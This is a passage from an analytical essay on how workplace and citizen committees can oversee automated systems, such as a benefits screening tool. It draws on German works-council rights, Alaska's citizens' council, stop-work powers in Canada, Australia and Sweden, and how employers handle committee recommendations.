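A more recent case shows that this test is still hard to meet. A biotechnology company hired consultants to design a new pay system, including 85 job profiles for a site with about 600 employees. The works council wanted its own expert for 16 hours, at a cost of about €4,500. The employer didn't agree, and in November 2025 a regional labour court sided with the employer, leaving the council without its own expert to review the consultants' work. Loschelder's *LAG Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (2026) explains that the court thought the council knew the jobs well enough to judge the profiles itself. A council must first try cheaper sources, including the company's own staff, and can't dismiss them all as being on the employer's side.

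Since 2021 the rule has been different for AI. When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, "it is deemed necessary to call on the advice of an expert" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). An employer can therefore no longer insist that the council ask the IT department first. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, tells employers to "enable and fund" the expert and warns that a dispute may delay the project.

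The two sides must still agree on which expert to hire, for how many hours and at what price, so the employer can dispute any of these. Michalke, Grüninger and Ruf (2018), in *Gut beraten!*, advise councils to get written consent, since an employer's silence doesn't count. They wrote before the AI rule, for a union-linked centre that sells this kind of advice. But two of the objections they prepare councils for, that the expert costs too much and that the employer won't work with this particular person, apply equally to AI. If the employer refuses, the council has to ask a court to replace its consent. In the pay case, 20 months passed between the council's decision to hire the expert and the appeal ruling, and software can change many times in that period. The council and employer can avoid this delay by agreeing on a permanent AI expert before a dispute arises, which the law expressly allows.

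Whether a council gets expert help can also depend on whether a system counts as AI. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an association of textile employers, notes that Germany has no legal definition of its own, although the EU's AI Act contains one. An employer who describes a rostering tool as ordinary software may therefore be able to hold the council to the stricter test. New York's argument about spreadsheets raised the same question of definition. Even when a council gets an expert, the expert can explain only what the employer and developer disclose. Möllenkamp, of the labour court in Lübeck, notes that developers' trade secrets limit what anyone can explain about off-the-shelf tools.

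Employers have always objected to this right. BVAU's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2021), a submission to parliament from an association of company employment lawyers, argued that unconditional access to experts would raise costs. The concern is reasonable, since the expert in the pay case would have charged about €280 an hour, and 380 hours of checking decisions at that rate would cost over €100,000. But caseworkers can recheck the files, and the expert would need only a few days to draw the sample, write the caseworkers' instructions and analyse the results.

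The right to an expert may change. In July 2026 the governing coalition published a plan to make introducing software and updates quicker and simpler while respecting works councils' rights (Bundesregierung, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, 2026). The plan doesn't single out the expert rule, but in it the coalition asked unions and employers to propose changes by mid-October. By December the two sides had agreed on a statement about AI's opportunities but not on the role of works councils, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

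Hiring experts one workplace at a time is also wasteful. If 200 companies use the same rostering tool, 200 works councils may each pay someone to find the same flaw or, more likely, most will never look. Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at a union-linked foundation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils will need AI standards set above company level. Another possibility is a permanent body that serves everyone exposed to the same hazard.

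### Alaska's citizens' council

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The people who lost most were fishers, Alaska Native villages and coastal towns, none of whom worked for the oil companies. They formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. In 1990 the council signed a contract with Alyeska, which runs the pipeline and tanker terminal for the oil companies. The contract gave the council about $2 million a year, access to the terminal and independence from Alyeska for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. Later that year, Congress wrote councils of this kind into the Oil Pollution Act.

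Towns and groups in the region, such as fishing and Native organisations, appoint the board. The oil companies have no seats, so this is not a joint committee, but it solves two of a joint committee's problems. It gives people who aren't employees a permanent body, and it has its own staff, volunteer technical committees and research budget. Since 1993 it has tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution, so it has records that don't depend on Alyeska. It can also hire engineers and scientists to check what the companies tell it.

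Funding is the council's weak point, because every three years it has to renegotiate the amount with Alyeska, the company it watches. But the contract and the federal law behind it make it hard for Alyeska to stop paying, which leaves the council much stronger than if it depended on the company's goodwill. The annual sum has risen to more than $3 million.

The council has had some clear effects. It helped establish a radar station that detects ice near the reef. It also campaigned to keep two tugs alongside each loaded tanker. Federal law required the escort only for single-hulled tankers, so the requirement would have disappeared as companies switched to double hulls. In 2010 Congress extended it to double-hulled tankers.

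The council's most useful contribution to the argument about experts may be a study it ran jointly with the shipping companies and the authorities. By the mid-1990s they disagreed about which safety measures worked, so they set up a joint steering committee and hired one team of consultants to simulate the tanker traffic in the sound. The resulting Prince William Sound Risk Assessment estimated that measures since the spill had already cut the risk of an oil spill by 75%, and that further steps could cut the frequency of accidents by another 68%. One of these steps was to station a more powerful tug at the entrance to the open sea. The companies then spent millions of dollars on improvements. If each side had hired its own consultants, they could have spent years arguing over whose model was right.

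These percentages come from a model, and the council can't take all the credit for them, since Congress, the Coast Guard and the companies also acted. The absence of another disaster is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there was a fair chance of avoiding one even if the risk per tanker had stayed the same. Tankers had loaded oil there for about 12 years before the one big spill, and shipments since then have averaged roughly half their earlier level. At the same risk per tanker, about 1.5 such spills would have been expected over the next 35 years, with a 23% chance of none. Still, the council helped get the tugs and radar put in place.

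A single benefits agency could hardly justify $2 million a year for a council. All the agencies that use the same tool might.

### What the experts don't know

Some of an AI committee's work needs technical skill, such as calculating how many cases to check or finding out whether an update has changed the tool's behaviour. Other tasks need someone who knows the casework. A caseworker can often say whether colleagues rarely override the tool because they trust it or because they are rushed. Applicants know things that statisticians and caseworkers don't, for example that people misunderstand a question on the form, or that a "temporary" suspension of benefits means missing the rent.

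A project at Ontario's government-run liquor retailer combined these kinds of knowledge. Workers at the chain, which has more than 500 stores, suspected that lifting and repetitive movements were injuring them. The employer had hired an ergonomist, but he mostly helped injured staff return to work quickly. It had also introduced a new scanner without testing it, and one worker said anyone could tell after a day that it was no good. *The Path from Survey Development to Knowledge Activism* (Carlan, Szymanski and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers' safety representatives turned to university researchers instead, with about $40,000 from their union.

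The researchers had a questionnaire for measuring physical strain. In an earlier test, committee members' answers had agreed moderately to well with a professional ergonomist's, so lay people could produce valid data with a good tool. But the questionnaire assumed a standard shift. After about 100 responses, the team learned that some shifts lasted only two hours, and changed the questions. In the 428 completed surveys, shop staff unexpectedly reported more strain than warehouse staff, probably because warehouses have forklifts and small shops don't have room for them.

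The questionnaire needed the researchers' expertise to be valid and the representatives' knowledge to ask the right questions. However, the results are less reliable than they look. Part-time staff made up about 70% of the workforce but only 16% of the responses, perhaps because they feared losing shifts, and the overall response rate is unknown.

For the benefits agency, it is probably best if applicants and caseworkers decide what to investigate, the statistician designs the check, and caseworkers judge whether each decision was right. Everyone then has to discuss which errors matter most. A statistician can calculate that a lower threshold would catch 50 more irregular claims and wrongly delay 200 honest ones, but has no special authority to say whether that's worth it.

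### AI as the members' adviser

With general-purpose AI models, a member with no technical training can now do much of the technical work. The models can explain a long test report in plain language, point out what it leaves out, and write and run the code for a statistical comparison. A caseworker with the pooled logs could ask for each group's error rate and margin of uncertainty and have them the same afternoon. The caseworker could also ask what work is involved in a change that the analyst says would take six months.

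Help from AI models narrows the gap in skill between committee members and managers, but not necessarily the gap in influence. Managers have the same models and more documents to give them. A model also can't analyse logs that the agency refuses to hand over, and a member who doesn't suspect a problem with self-employed applicants may never ask about it. Members who already suspect a problem but have never been able to prove it probably gain the most.

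The risk is greatest when the adviser comes from the same developer as the system under review, because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the benefits tool makes 100 errors a day in 5,000 decisions, and the committee uses an AI model to recheck them all. If the tool and the checker share an underlying model, the checker may misread the same payslips in the same way. If it repeats 60 of the 100 mistakes, the committee will find only 40 errors and, without anyone cheating, report an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%.

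A developer also decides how its model responds to questions about the company's own products, and it may keep a record of the questions. If members use the agency's account, the agency may keep a record too, and its managers could find out before the meeting what the caseworkers are investigating. Members also can't paste applicants' medical details into just any app on their phones.

A committee can reduce these risks fairly cheaply. It can use a model from a different developer, on a secure account that the agency pays for but can't read. It can also mix 50 files with known errors into the batch and count how many the model finds. If it finds 45, members have some reason to trust it, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. People should still recheck a random sample by hand, including some files the model passed. The outside expert is a good person to set this up, and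 would then need fewer hours for other work.

### When the expert takes over

A more capable expert increases the danger that members stop thinking for themselves. Meetings can turn into a conversation between the agency's data scientist and the committee's, while the caseworkers and applicants just agree. Canadian unions had a similar worry about safety training. They rejected the idea that safety was a neutral technical matter, and feared that courses would leave out its economic and political side. Sass described the issue as one of power, of "who tells whom to do what and how fast". Somebody chooses the speed of a conveyor belt, even though it looks like an engineering setting, and the same is true of a screening tool's threshold.

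Some German critics make the related complaint that the AI rule treats works councils as unable to contribute anything useful on AI. This seems unfair, since the law gives councils a right to an expert without obliging them to use it. Members without their own expert are also still influenced by what they hear from the employer's.

The objection is still a good reason to limit the expert's role. Quebec's doctor had no vote. The German court in the pay case said an expert's job is to supply knowledge the council lacks on specific questions, and that the expert may not negotiate for the council. The employer won that case, but this part of the ruling also protects the council's members. A committee could also require the expert to answer members' written questions and explain the results in words that applicants can follow. If members can't explain a finding to the people they represent, they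 should send it back.

Working with experts can also make lay members more confident. A union safety officer on the liquor store project recalled wondering at first what the academics needed her for, until "you realize that you have something to bring". By the end, the workers had better evidence than their employer had ever given them. The university researcher presented it to the chain's joint provincial committee, whose management member had no authority to act on it. The study appeared in the minutes of nine quarterly meetings from February 2017 to February 2020, but the committee took no joint action.

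## The power to stop the work

The liquor store workers had good evidence but no way to make their employer act on it. Some safety laws give workers more leverage by letting them stop dangerous work. In the weakest version, a worker can only refuse to do a job themselves. In a stronger one, a worker member and a management member of the committee can together halt the job for everyone. Some laws let a trained representative halt it alone, and in the strongest version it then stays halted until a government inspector rules.

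### One worker refuses

When a packer in Ontario refuses to run a conveyor, the conveyor doesn't have to stop. While everyone waits for an inspector, the employer can give the job to another worker after telling them about the refusal and the reasons for it. Some workers, including firefighters and hospital staff, can't refuse if the danger is a normal part of their job or if refusing would directly endanger someone else.

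The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much the right to refuse work depends on the inspector. According to the Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears* (2020), the province averaged fewer than four refusals a week in January and February 2020, then had 83 in one week in March. By late April, the labour ministry had upheld none of the 213 refusals over the virus. Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* put the total at almost 300 by June, with one upheld. Global News (2020) reported that Quebec had accepted 22 by about the same date, although Ontario workers had filed more than three-quarters of the two provinces' 5,700 complaints about the virus.

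Ontario's ministry treated a refusal to work as an ordinary complaint if the risk was not immediate. Stephanie Premji, a labour studies professor, told the news site PressProgress that this seemed to mean workers could refuse only after a confirmed case in their workplace. She suspected that officials took visible, imminent risks more seriously than invisible ones.

Only one of almost 300 refusals succeeded, but the ministry pointed out that employers and workers often settle these disputes without an order, and some workers may have got masks or screens that way. Quebec also had a worse outbreak that spring. Still, two provinces with similar rights reached very different results, and Premji's explanation is plausible. It is also discouraging for AI oversight, because a caseworker who refuses to process a screening tool's results because its error rate may have doubled is in much the same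 position as a worker with no confirmed case.

### Why Ontario requires two people to agree

Ontario nearly gave its representatives a much stronger power. Bill 208, the 1990 law that made training compulsory, would originally have let a certified worker member stop work alone, but only if the employer was breaking the safety law and a delay in controlling the hazard could seriously endanger a worker. Bernard explains that the training was meant to prepare members to use this power. Business groups objected, and the government dropped the power but kept the training. The unions and the labour-backed New Democratic Party then opposed the bill.

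Under the final version, the certified worker member and the certified management member must both agree to stop work. If they disagree, someone calls an inspector and work continues in the meantime, although individual workers can still refuse to work. The New Democrats won the next election but did not change this rule.

Employers had reason to worry about letting one representative stop work, because a stoppage costs them money immediately and the representative could use it to put pressure on them over wages. Requiring a second person to agree makes this much harder, but it also makes it harder to stop dangerous work. If a worker member and a management member, judging independently, would each stop 80% of dangerous jobs and 10% of safe ones, requiring both to agree would reduce those figures to 64% and 1%. In practice, the management member may be slower to agree, since they would be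 halting production that their own boss wants.

Bill 208 left two ways for a worker member to gain the power to act alone. An adjudicator can grant it where the joint procedure doesn't protect workers well enough, or the employer can grant it in a letter to the committee. The second route could be useful for AI oversight, because a benefits agency could give its committee a similar power without a new law.

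### Representatives who can act alone

WorkSafe Victoria's *Provisional improvement notices and direction to cease work* describes two powers held by elected safety representatives in the Australian state of Victoria. The first applies when a breach of safety law is continuing or likely to happen again. After consulting the employer, the representative can issue a notice that requires a fix by a stated date, at least eight days away. An employer who disagrees has seven days to call in an inspector, and one who neither complies nor calls an inspector may be committing an offence. A Victorian employer who doesn't want to comply therefore has to challenge the notice, whereas an Ontario employer can turn down a committee's recommendation by giving reasons.

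The second power covers immediate threats. The representative must again consult the employer, but if they can't agree, either can direct workers to stop. An inspector must then come as soon as possible if either side asks. Disagreement therefore leads to a stoppage in Victoria, whereas in Ontario the work continues.

Sweden's rule is similar but makes it clearer who has to act next. *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, guidance from the national work environment authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), says a representative may stop work that poses a serious and immediate danger to life or health. If the employer agrees, it fixes the problem and work resumes once the representative is satisfied. Otherwise, the employer has to call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and either bans the work or lets it resume. Either side can appeal to a court.

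The paper workers' union, Pappers, prints the relevant section of Swedish law on its form for these stoppages, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). The section also covers agency workers, and it frees the representative from paying for any damage a stoppage causes. Few representatives would risk stopping a paper mill if they might have to pay for a day's lost production.

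These powers would not cover most of the harm from a benefits tool. Someone whose application is wrongly rejected can lose their home, but that would rarely count as an immediate danger to life or health. Victoria's improvement notices look more promising, since they don't require an immediate threat. They can enforce the state's 2025 regulations on psychological health, so a representative could perhaps use one against a rostering tool that sets impossible workloads. But a notice generally has to concern the representative's own group of workers, which leaves out benefit applicants.

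New South Wales has linked AI to safety law more explicitly. According to SafeWork NSW, the state's 2026 Act confirms that a business's general duty to protect workers covers digital work systems. Once that part of the Act starts, safety representatives should find it easier to use their existing powers against such systems. The Act also gives union officials help with inspections, but the new inspection power doesn't let them switch anything off.

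### How often representatives stop work

Representatives don't seem to use these powers much. Sweden has about five million people in work, and its work environment authority, Arbetsmiljöverket, handled 112 disputed stoppages in 2025, compared with between 76 and 103 in each of the previous four years. The true total is higher, because nobody has to report a stoppage that the employer accepts. Representatives more often ask the authority to step in without stopping work, which they did 469 times that year.

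Health and social care accounted for 36 of the disputes and education for 19, and the most common reasons were threats or violence and the indoor environment. The authority carried out only 51 inspections, because it often got the two sides to agree or it decided from documents and phone calls. Its annual figures don't include how often it sided with the representative, so they can't show whether most stoppages were justified.

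The most detailed evidence comes from coal mines in Queensland, Australia. Each mine can have up to two site representatives, who are working miners and can stop work that poses an immediate danger. The mining union also employs up to three full-time representatives for the whole industry, who can stop work whenever they believe the risk is unacceptable. By law, both kinds of representative may use their powers only for safety and must not hold up production unnecessarily.

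*Safeguarding Workers* (Walters, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,165 inspection reports from 19 of these mines, including reports by government inspectors, and drew on interviews with 23 current and former representatives. Only 24 of the reports by the union's full-time industry representatives, or 5%, involved a stoppage. About a quarter of those stoppages covered a whole mining operation, and the rest covered one area or one kind of equipment. All but one concerned a hazard that could kill. Site representatives stopped work in three reports, all from the same mine. Government inspectors stopped work in 2% of their reports, a lower rate than the industry representatives, but the two groups may not have visited equally dangerous places.

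The Queensland Resources Council, which represents mining companies, accused the three industry representatives of abusing their power to stop work, according to OHS Career's undated report *CFMEU threatens to close Queensland mines on safety proposal*. The council wanted them to apply to a government inspector, who would decide whether to close a mine. The union threatened to close mines if the state adopted the proposal, which was unlikely to reassure companies that it would keep safety separate from industrial disputes.

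Walters and colleagues found no case in which government inspectors had judged a representative's notice improper. The union funded their study and supplied the reports, and the inspectors ruled only on the few notices that managers had challenged. Still, managers who believed a stoppage was an abuse had good reason to challenge it. Abuse may have happened, but the evidence for it seems to be mostly the companies' own claims.

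### How an unused power can still work

Counting stoppages probably understates what the power achieves, because the threat of a stoppage can be enough to get a hazard fixed. Suppose a new conveyor guard costs $2,000 and a day without the conveyor costs $5,000. If the plant's manager thinks there is an even chance that the representative will stop the line for a day, ignoring the problem has an expected cost of $2,500. Buying the guard is cheaper, even without counting the cost of injuries. If the manager buys it, the representative has no need to stop the line, and the power's effect doesn't appear in the annual figures.

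The Queensland interviews fit this account. One site representative had stopped work about four times in eight years, and usually gave people a chance to fix a problem first. Representatives told Walters and colleagues that having the power to stop work made them more confident that managers would take ordinary discussions seriously. They took care to stay within the law, because a stoppage that looked like an industrial tactic would have damaged their standing with inspectors.

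A power can also go unused because people are afraid to use it. Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Guardians of Mine Safety*, compared coal and metal mines in New South Wales. Coal mines have both site and industry representatives, as in Queensland. Metal mines lost their industry representative in 2004, and in 2013 the state replaced their site representatives with the general kind found in other industries. Metal miners described serious hazards that stayed unresolved for years. Even those who were willing to stop a job knew of others who had been moved to different tasks after doing so. Coal miners had some fears too, but said their representatives were effective and the industry representatives backed them up.

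A mining union commissioned this study to support bringing back the metal miners' representatives, and the 48 interviewees were workers, representatives and union officials, with no managers. The study can't show that the change in representation caused the fear, but it gives a reason not to take a low number of stoppages as a sign that there are no problems. To find out, someone would have to ask the representatives whether they had ever wanted to stop a job and decided against it.

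### What there is to stop in an AI system

An AI system can stop in several ways, unlike a conveyor, which is either running or not. The table lists these ways for the benefits agency, from the smallest stop to the largest.

| Form of stoppage | Who can technically do it | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one output | The caseworker, if the software allows an override | Someone with the time and authority to decide the case |
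| Suspending one function, such as scoring self-employed applicants | The agency, if the tool has a setting for it; otherwise the developer | Manual decisions for that group |
| Returning to an earlier version | Usually the developer; the agency, if it runs the tool itself and kept the old version | An old version that still works with current forms and rules, and has known test results |
| Withdrawing the system | The agency, by no longer using it | Enough trained staff to make every decision |

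Refusing an output is like an individual worker's refusal, and has the same weakness. A caseworker who overrides one bad score helps one applicant, while the tool makes thousands of other decisions that day. If the software sends rejection letters automatically, the caseworker may not even get the chance to override that one score.

Suspending a function is often the best choice when the fault affects a particular kind of case, but the agency can do it only if the developer built in a setting for it. The committee should therefore ask for that setting before the agency buys the tool.

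Returning to an earlier version is quick if somebody has prepared for it. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the agency may not have access to earlier versions, and the developer may not want to bring back a retired model for one customer. The agency could require the developer to keep the previous version available for, say, six months after each update, but that version may have its own faults, including a security flaw that the update fixed.

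Withdrawal, which looks like the simplest option, requires the agency to be able to do the work without the tool. After five years of automated screening, the caseworkers who remember how to screen by hand may have left, and their replacements may never have learned. The agency may also have cut its staff because the tool was doing the work. A committee with the legal power to withdraw the tool would then have little leverage, because everyone would know that the agency couldn't manage without it. A workable fallback makes the threat of a stoppage believable, so committee members should care about staffing and training as much as about the power to withdraw the tool.

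Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers must design those systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard an output or halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. But those people work for the deployer, and the Act gives no such power to employees' representatives or to people outside the organisation.

Workers who can't stop an algorithm can sometimes strike instead. In 2024, members of the United Workers Union took industrial action at distribution centres of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, partly over a system that used an algorithm to set productivity targets. *NSW proposes regulation of workplace AI*, an article on the union safety site OHS Reps, describes the union's complaint that the system put unsafe pressure on staff. A strike is an expensive way to challenge a performance target because it also stops deliveries. If a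 representative had been able to suspend the targets until an inspector had looked at them, the warehouses could have stayed open.

### Consent before the system starts

Germany's works councils can delay an AI system before anyone uses it. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can secure conditions on a system's use this way, but it has no permanent veto. If an employer goes ahead without consent or a board decision, the council can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop.

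German courts apply this right to any technology capable of monitoring employees, whether or not the employer wants to use it that way. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court let stand a decision that the right covered attendance records kept in an Excel spreadsheet.

The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. Employees used the chatbot in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it. The court concluded that the employer had no new means of monitoring them.

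The works council doesn't have to prove that a system is dangerous or faulty, so this right is much easier to use against software than a safety stoppage. But the right is meant to protect employees from surveillance. It would require the agency to get the council's consent if the benefits tool recorded which caseworkers overrode its recommendations, but not if the tool recorded nothing about staff, however many applicants it wrongly rejected. Where consent is required, the council could ask for regular error checks in return, and the agency might well agree to avoid months before the conciliation board.

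The right also applies when an update changes how a system can monitor staff. Employers complain that this is slow, and the German coalition's July 2026 plan to simplify software updates is partly a response. A fair compromise would let urgent security fixes go ahead at once, with the council reviewing them afterwards, while updates that add new ways of measuring people would wait for consent.

French works councils have a weaker right, since an employer must consult them about new technology but can then ignore their opinion. They can still win a delay. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun a pilot before its works council had finished the consultation. The company argued that the pilot was only a test, but the court considered that the company had started to introduce the tools because staff were already using them. This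 matters because a pilot can easily become permanent before a committee gets its first briefing.

People who are not employees can't use any of these rights, but they can sometimes sue. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups, two well-known writers and the country's largest union federation had brought the case. The court held that the law behind the system violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI, which no advisory committee could have ordered, but the case took almost two years.

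### When stopping does more harm

Stopping a benefits tool can hurt people in a way that stopping a conveyor doesn't. Someone still has to decide the applications, and caseworkers make mistakes too. After Amsterdam ended Smart Check, the city went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased. A committee with the power to stop a tool therefore needs a way to judge whether applicants would be better off without it.

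A simple rule compares the errors expected in each case. Let p be the probability that the tool has developed a fault. If the agency keeps using it, the expected error rate is:

p × faulty rate + (1 − p) × normal rate

If the agency stops using it, the error rate is the manual rate. Stopping leads to fewer errors when the manual rate is lower than the expected rate above, which is the same as:

p × (faulty rate − manual rate) > (1 − p) × (manual rate − normal rate)

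The left side is the errors that stopping would prevent if the tool is faulty, weighted by the chance that it is faulty. The right side is the errors that stopping would add if the tool is fine, weighted by the chance that it is fine.

Suppose the tool normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, and the caseworkers who would replace it get 3% wrong. If the suspected fault would raise the tool's error rate to 4%, stopping the tool prevents one error per 100 decisions if the fault is real and adds one if it isn't. The committee should then stop the tool if the fault is more than 50% likely to be real. If the fault would raise the error rate to 6%, stopping prevents three errors per 100 decisions or adds one, so the threshold falls to 25%. When a suspected fault is serious enough, the committee should stop the tool even if it is probably working properly.

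The quality of the fallback matters just as much. If better training cut the caseworkers' error rate from 3% to 2.5%, the threshold for the smaller fault would fall from 50% to 25%. If caseworkers got 5% wrong, stopping a tool with a 4% error rate would increase errors, even if everyone were certain the tool had the fault.

Members also need an estimate of p, which they can get from a quick check. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that last night's update raised the error rate from 2% to 6%. Caseworkers recheck 100 randomly chosen decisions, which takes about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each, and find five errors. That result is about 4.6 times as likely if the error rate is 6% as if it is 2%. The odds of a fault rise from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 2, so p is now about 34%, and the committee should stop the tool. If they had found four errors, p would be only about 14%, and the committee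 should keep the tool running and check more cases. Nobody should treat the threshold as exact, because a single file can change the decision. Managers and caseworkers may also disagree about the initial 10%, which is a judgement.

The rule counts every error equally, but wrongly refusing someone's rent money is usually worse than overpaying someone by $20. An error the agency can correct next week is also less serious than one that leads to an eviction. Members can replace the error rates with estimates of harm, but then they have to agree on how much worse one error is than another.

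An average can also hide a fault that affects few people. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed, and the update raises the error rate for them to 10% while leaving it at 2% for everyone else. The overall rate is 2.4%, still better than the caseworkers' 3%, so under the rule the agency should never withdraw the whole tool over this fault, even if the fault is certain. But if members apply the rule to self-employed applicants alone, stopping prevents seven errors per 100 decisions if the fault is real and adds one if it isn't, so they should suspend the tool for that group if p is above 12.5%. This is the strongest reason to insist on being able to suspend one function at a time.

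Delay is the other large omission. If caseworkers can decide only 3,000 applications a day, stopping a tool that handles 5,000 leaves 2,000 more people waiting each day, or 10,000 after five working days. With the larger fault, deciding all the week's applications by hand would eventually prevent about 750 errors. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how many of the 10,000 can't pay their rent while they wait.

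The agency could often avoid most of this delay by letting the tool's approvals stand and having caseworkers decide only the applications the tool would reject. If those are a fifth of the total, they come to 1,000 a day, well within what the staff can handle. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, and the agency would have to recover it or write it off. During a short stoppage, this is usually better than leaving eligible people with nothing.

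The rule is useless without the manual error rate, which few agencies are likely to know once a tool has taken over. The benefits agency could measure its rate by switching the tool off for a morning twice a year and rechecking a sample of the caseworkers' decisions. This would also show whether the off switch works and whether staff still know how to do the job manually.

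## What happens to a committee's recommendations

Committees mostly write recommendations and seldom stop anything themselves, so the effect of those recommendations depends on what the employer does with them. Suppose the packing plant's committee votes unanimously to replace the loose conveyor guard, but the manager doesn't want to pay for it. What the manager must do next varies widely, even between Canadian provinces.

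### From no answer to a binding one

In New Brunswick, an employer may not have to act on a committee's recommendation. Employers there must cooperate with the committee, but OHS Insider, a trade site for safety managers, notes that the province's Act doesn't specify what they must do about a recommendation. A committee easily becomes symbolic under a rule like this, because the employer can ignore a recommendation even if the committee keeps asking about it.

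In 1990, after critics complained about deadlocked committees, Ontario introduced a 21-day deadline for replying in writing to a committee's recommendations. Co-chairs could not send a recommendation alone until 2012, according to the Government of Ontario's published text of the Act. Before then, managers could apparently keep the 21 days from starting by withholding their agreement to a recommendation.

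The manager must now answer, but doesn't need good reasons to refuse, so "the present guard is adequate" would probably be enough. Agreeing may be even easier, because the Act's section on committees has no rule for what happens when the promised date passes. A manager who wants to avoid an argument can accept the new guard, schedule it for next year, and postpone it when that date arrives, and the records would still look good.

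Other provinces have fixed parts of this problem. Newfoundland requires the employer to send the committee written updates until it has finished the work. In British Columbia, according to OHS Insider's *Around the Provinces Responding to JHSC Recommendations*, an employer who can't reply within 21 days must explain the delay. If the committee finds the explanation unreasonable, a co-chair can report the employer to the provincial board, which may order a deadline for the reply, though that deadline doesn't cover the recommended work itself.

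Most Canadian laws don't cover what happens when the two sides of a committee can't agree. Bernard names Quebec as the exception, because either side there can ask the provincial safety commission for a binding decision. But the current law, reproduced in ASP Construction's *An Act respecting occupational health and safety* (2025), limits this to disputes over training and information programmes and the choice of personal protective equipment. Before either side can take an unresolved dispute to the commission, the workers' side must put its proposal in writing and the employer must explain in writing where it disagrees.

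Even in Quebec, a committee could only recommend a conveyor guard, because a guard is neither training nor personal equipment. The workers could get a binding ruling on the gloves they wear beside the conveyor. At the benefits agency, a similar rule would let caseworkers insist on better training in how to override the screening tool, but managers would still control the tool's threshold. A committee like this can win regularly and still have no effect on the main hazard. The scope of Quebec's committees has also shrunk, since their listed functions no longer include choosing the workplace doctor.

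Quebec's legislators presumably kept the rule narrow because a broader one would let an outside body decide how a company spends its money. That concern is fair for a new production line, but weaker when both sides accept that a hazard is real and dispute only who pays and when.

The remaining route is an inspector, who can order the manager to fix the guard if it breaks safety law. But the inspector enforces only the law, so nobody can enforce a recommendation that goes beyond the legal minimum. This would be a common problem for AI. Few laws set a maximum error rate for a tool like the benefits agency's, so an inspector who agreed with the committee that 4% is too high would have no rule to apply.

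Inspectors may also send the problem back to the committee. The safety director of the union that represented Ontario's inspectors complained that after the 1978 Act, inspectors rarely issued orders and instead referred unresolved issues to the joint committee (Egarian 1990, *Joint Committees*). This returned the problem to a committee that had gone to the inspector because it couldn't make the employer act.

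### What Ontario found in 1986

Ontario's 1986 survey of more than 3,000 workplaces is still unusually good evidence on whether employers follow such rules, because it covered both whether committees existed and what they did. It found that 93% of workplaces had the required committee (88% of those without a union and 96% of those with one). This is impressive by the standards of most regulation, particularly as the requirement was only a few years old and inspectors hardly ever penalised anyone for ignoring it.

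Full compliance was much rarer, at about 22%, but this does not show that the other 78% had symbolic committees. According to the survey's summary, most firms complied with most features of the Act, and full compliance is likely to be low when there are many rules. If, hypothetically, the Act had ten requirements and each firm had an 86% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest, only about 22% of firms (0.86 to the power of 10) would meet all ten. The figure is therefore compatible with fairly good behaviour.

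Some of the failures were serious, however. On about 35% of committees, management had either appointed the worker members or overseen the choice of volunteers. In workplaces without unions, 38% of committees never reported back to a meeting of workers, compared with 17.5% in unionised ones. A committee hardly seems joint if management picks the workers' representatives and they never report to the workers.

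Even so, about 59% of worker members rated their committee's record on safety very positively, and 56% of managers rated it between "more than adequate" and "excellent". Around 90% of managers described relations on the committee as cooperative, trusting and friendly.

These ratings are weak evidence that the committees reduced injuries. Members mostly see the meetings, which can be friendly because the employer accepts good recommendations or because nobody makes expensive ones. Managers in particular have reason to like a committee that gives them useful information and leaves every decision to them. Worker members may also change their minds about what is reasonable. Bernard cites a study of Saskatchewan by Bryce and Manga, who noticed that worker members came to "understand" the company's financial constraints. Sass thought this apparent maturity, with fewer disputes and concerns, might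 just mean that the company had captured the committee.

Even an honest and independent member can't see an effect of a few percent in a single workplace. That may be why members in the Massachusetts study were much more positive about their committees than the inspection records suggest they should have been.

Egarian adds that ten years after Ontario's law, injury rates had not fallen, serious lost-time claims had risen by more than 30%, and permanent disability claims had more than doubled. So members can be satisfied with their committees while the province's injury record gets worse. These raw figures don't show that the committees failed, since the workforce, the compensation rules and workers' willingness to claim may all have changed. The later study of individual Ontario firms found that accidents fell where both sides were sympathetic.

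Low satisfaction ratings from members would be more informative than high ones, because unhappy members probably know of recommendations that were never carried out. To judge its committee, a benefits agency could skip the satisfaction survey and count how many recommendations managers accepted and how many they carried out by the promised date, then check whether the error rate fell. It should also record what each recommendation cost, because a committee with a 95% success rate may have learned to ask only for minor, inexpensive things such as posters.

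### Where the expensive recommendations went

In 1985 the Public Employees Federation, a union of more than 57,000 professional and technical New York State employees, negotiated what looked like a very good system of joint committees at the workplace, agency and state levels. More than 200 local committees met every quarter, inspected buildings and investigated accidents. The union and the state trained 500 managers and 500 union members together for two days, and the contract set aside $900,000 for health and safety.

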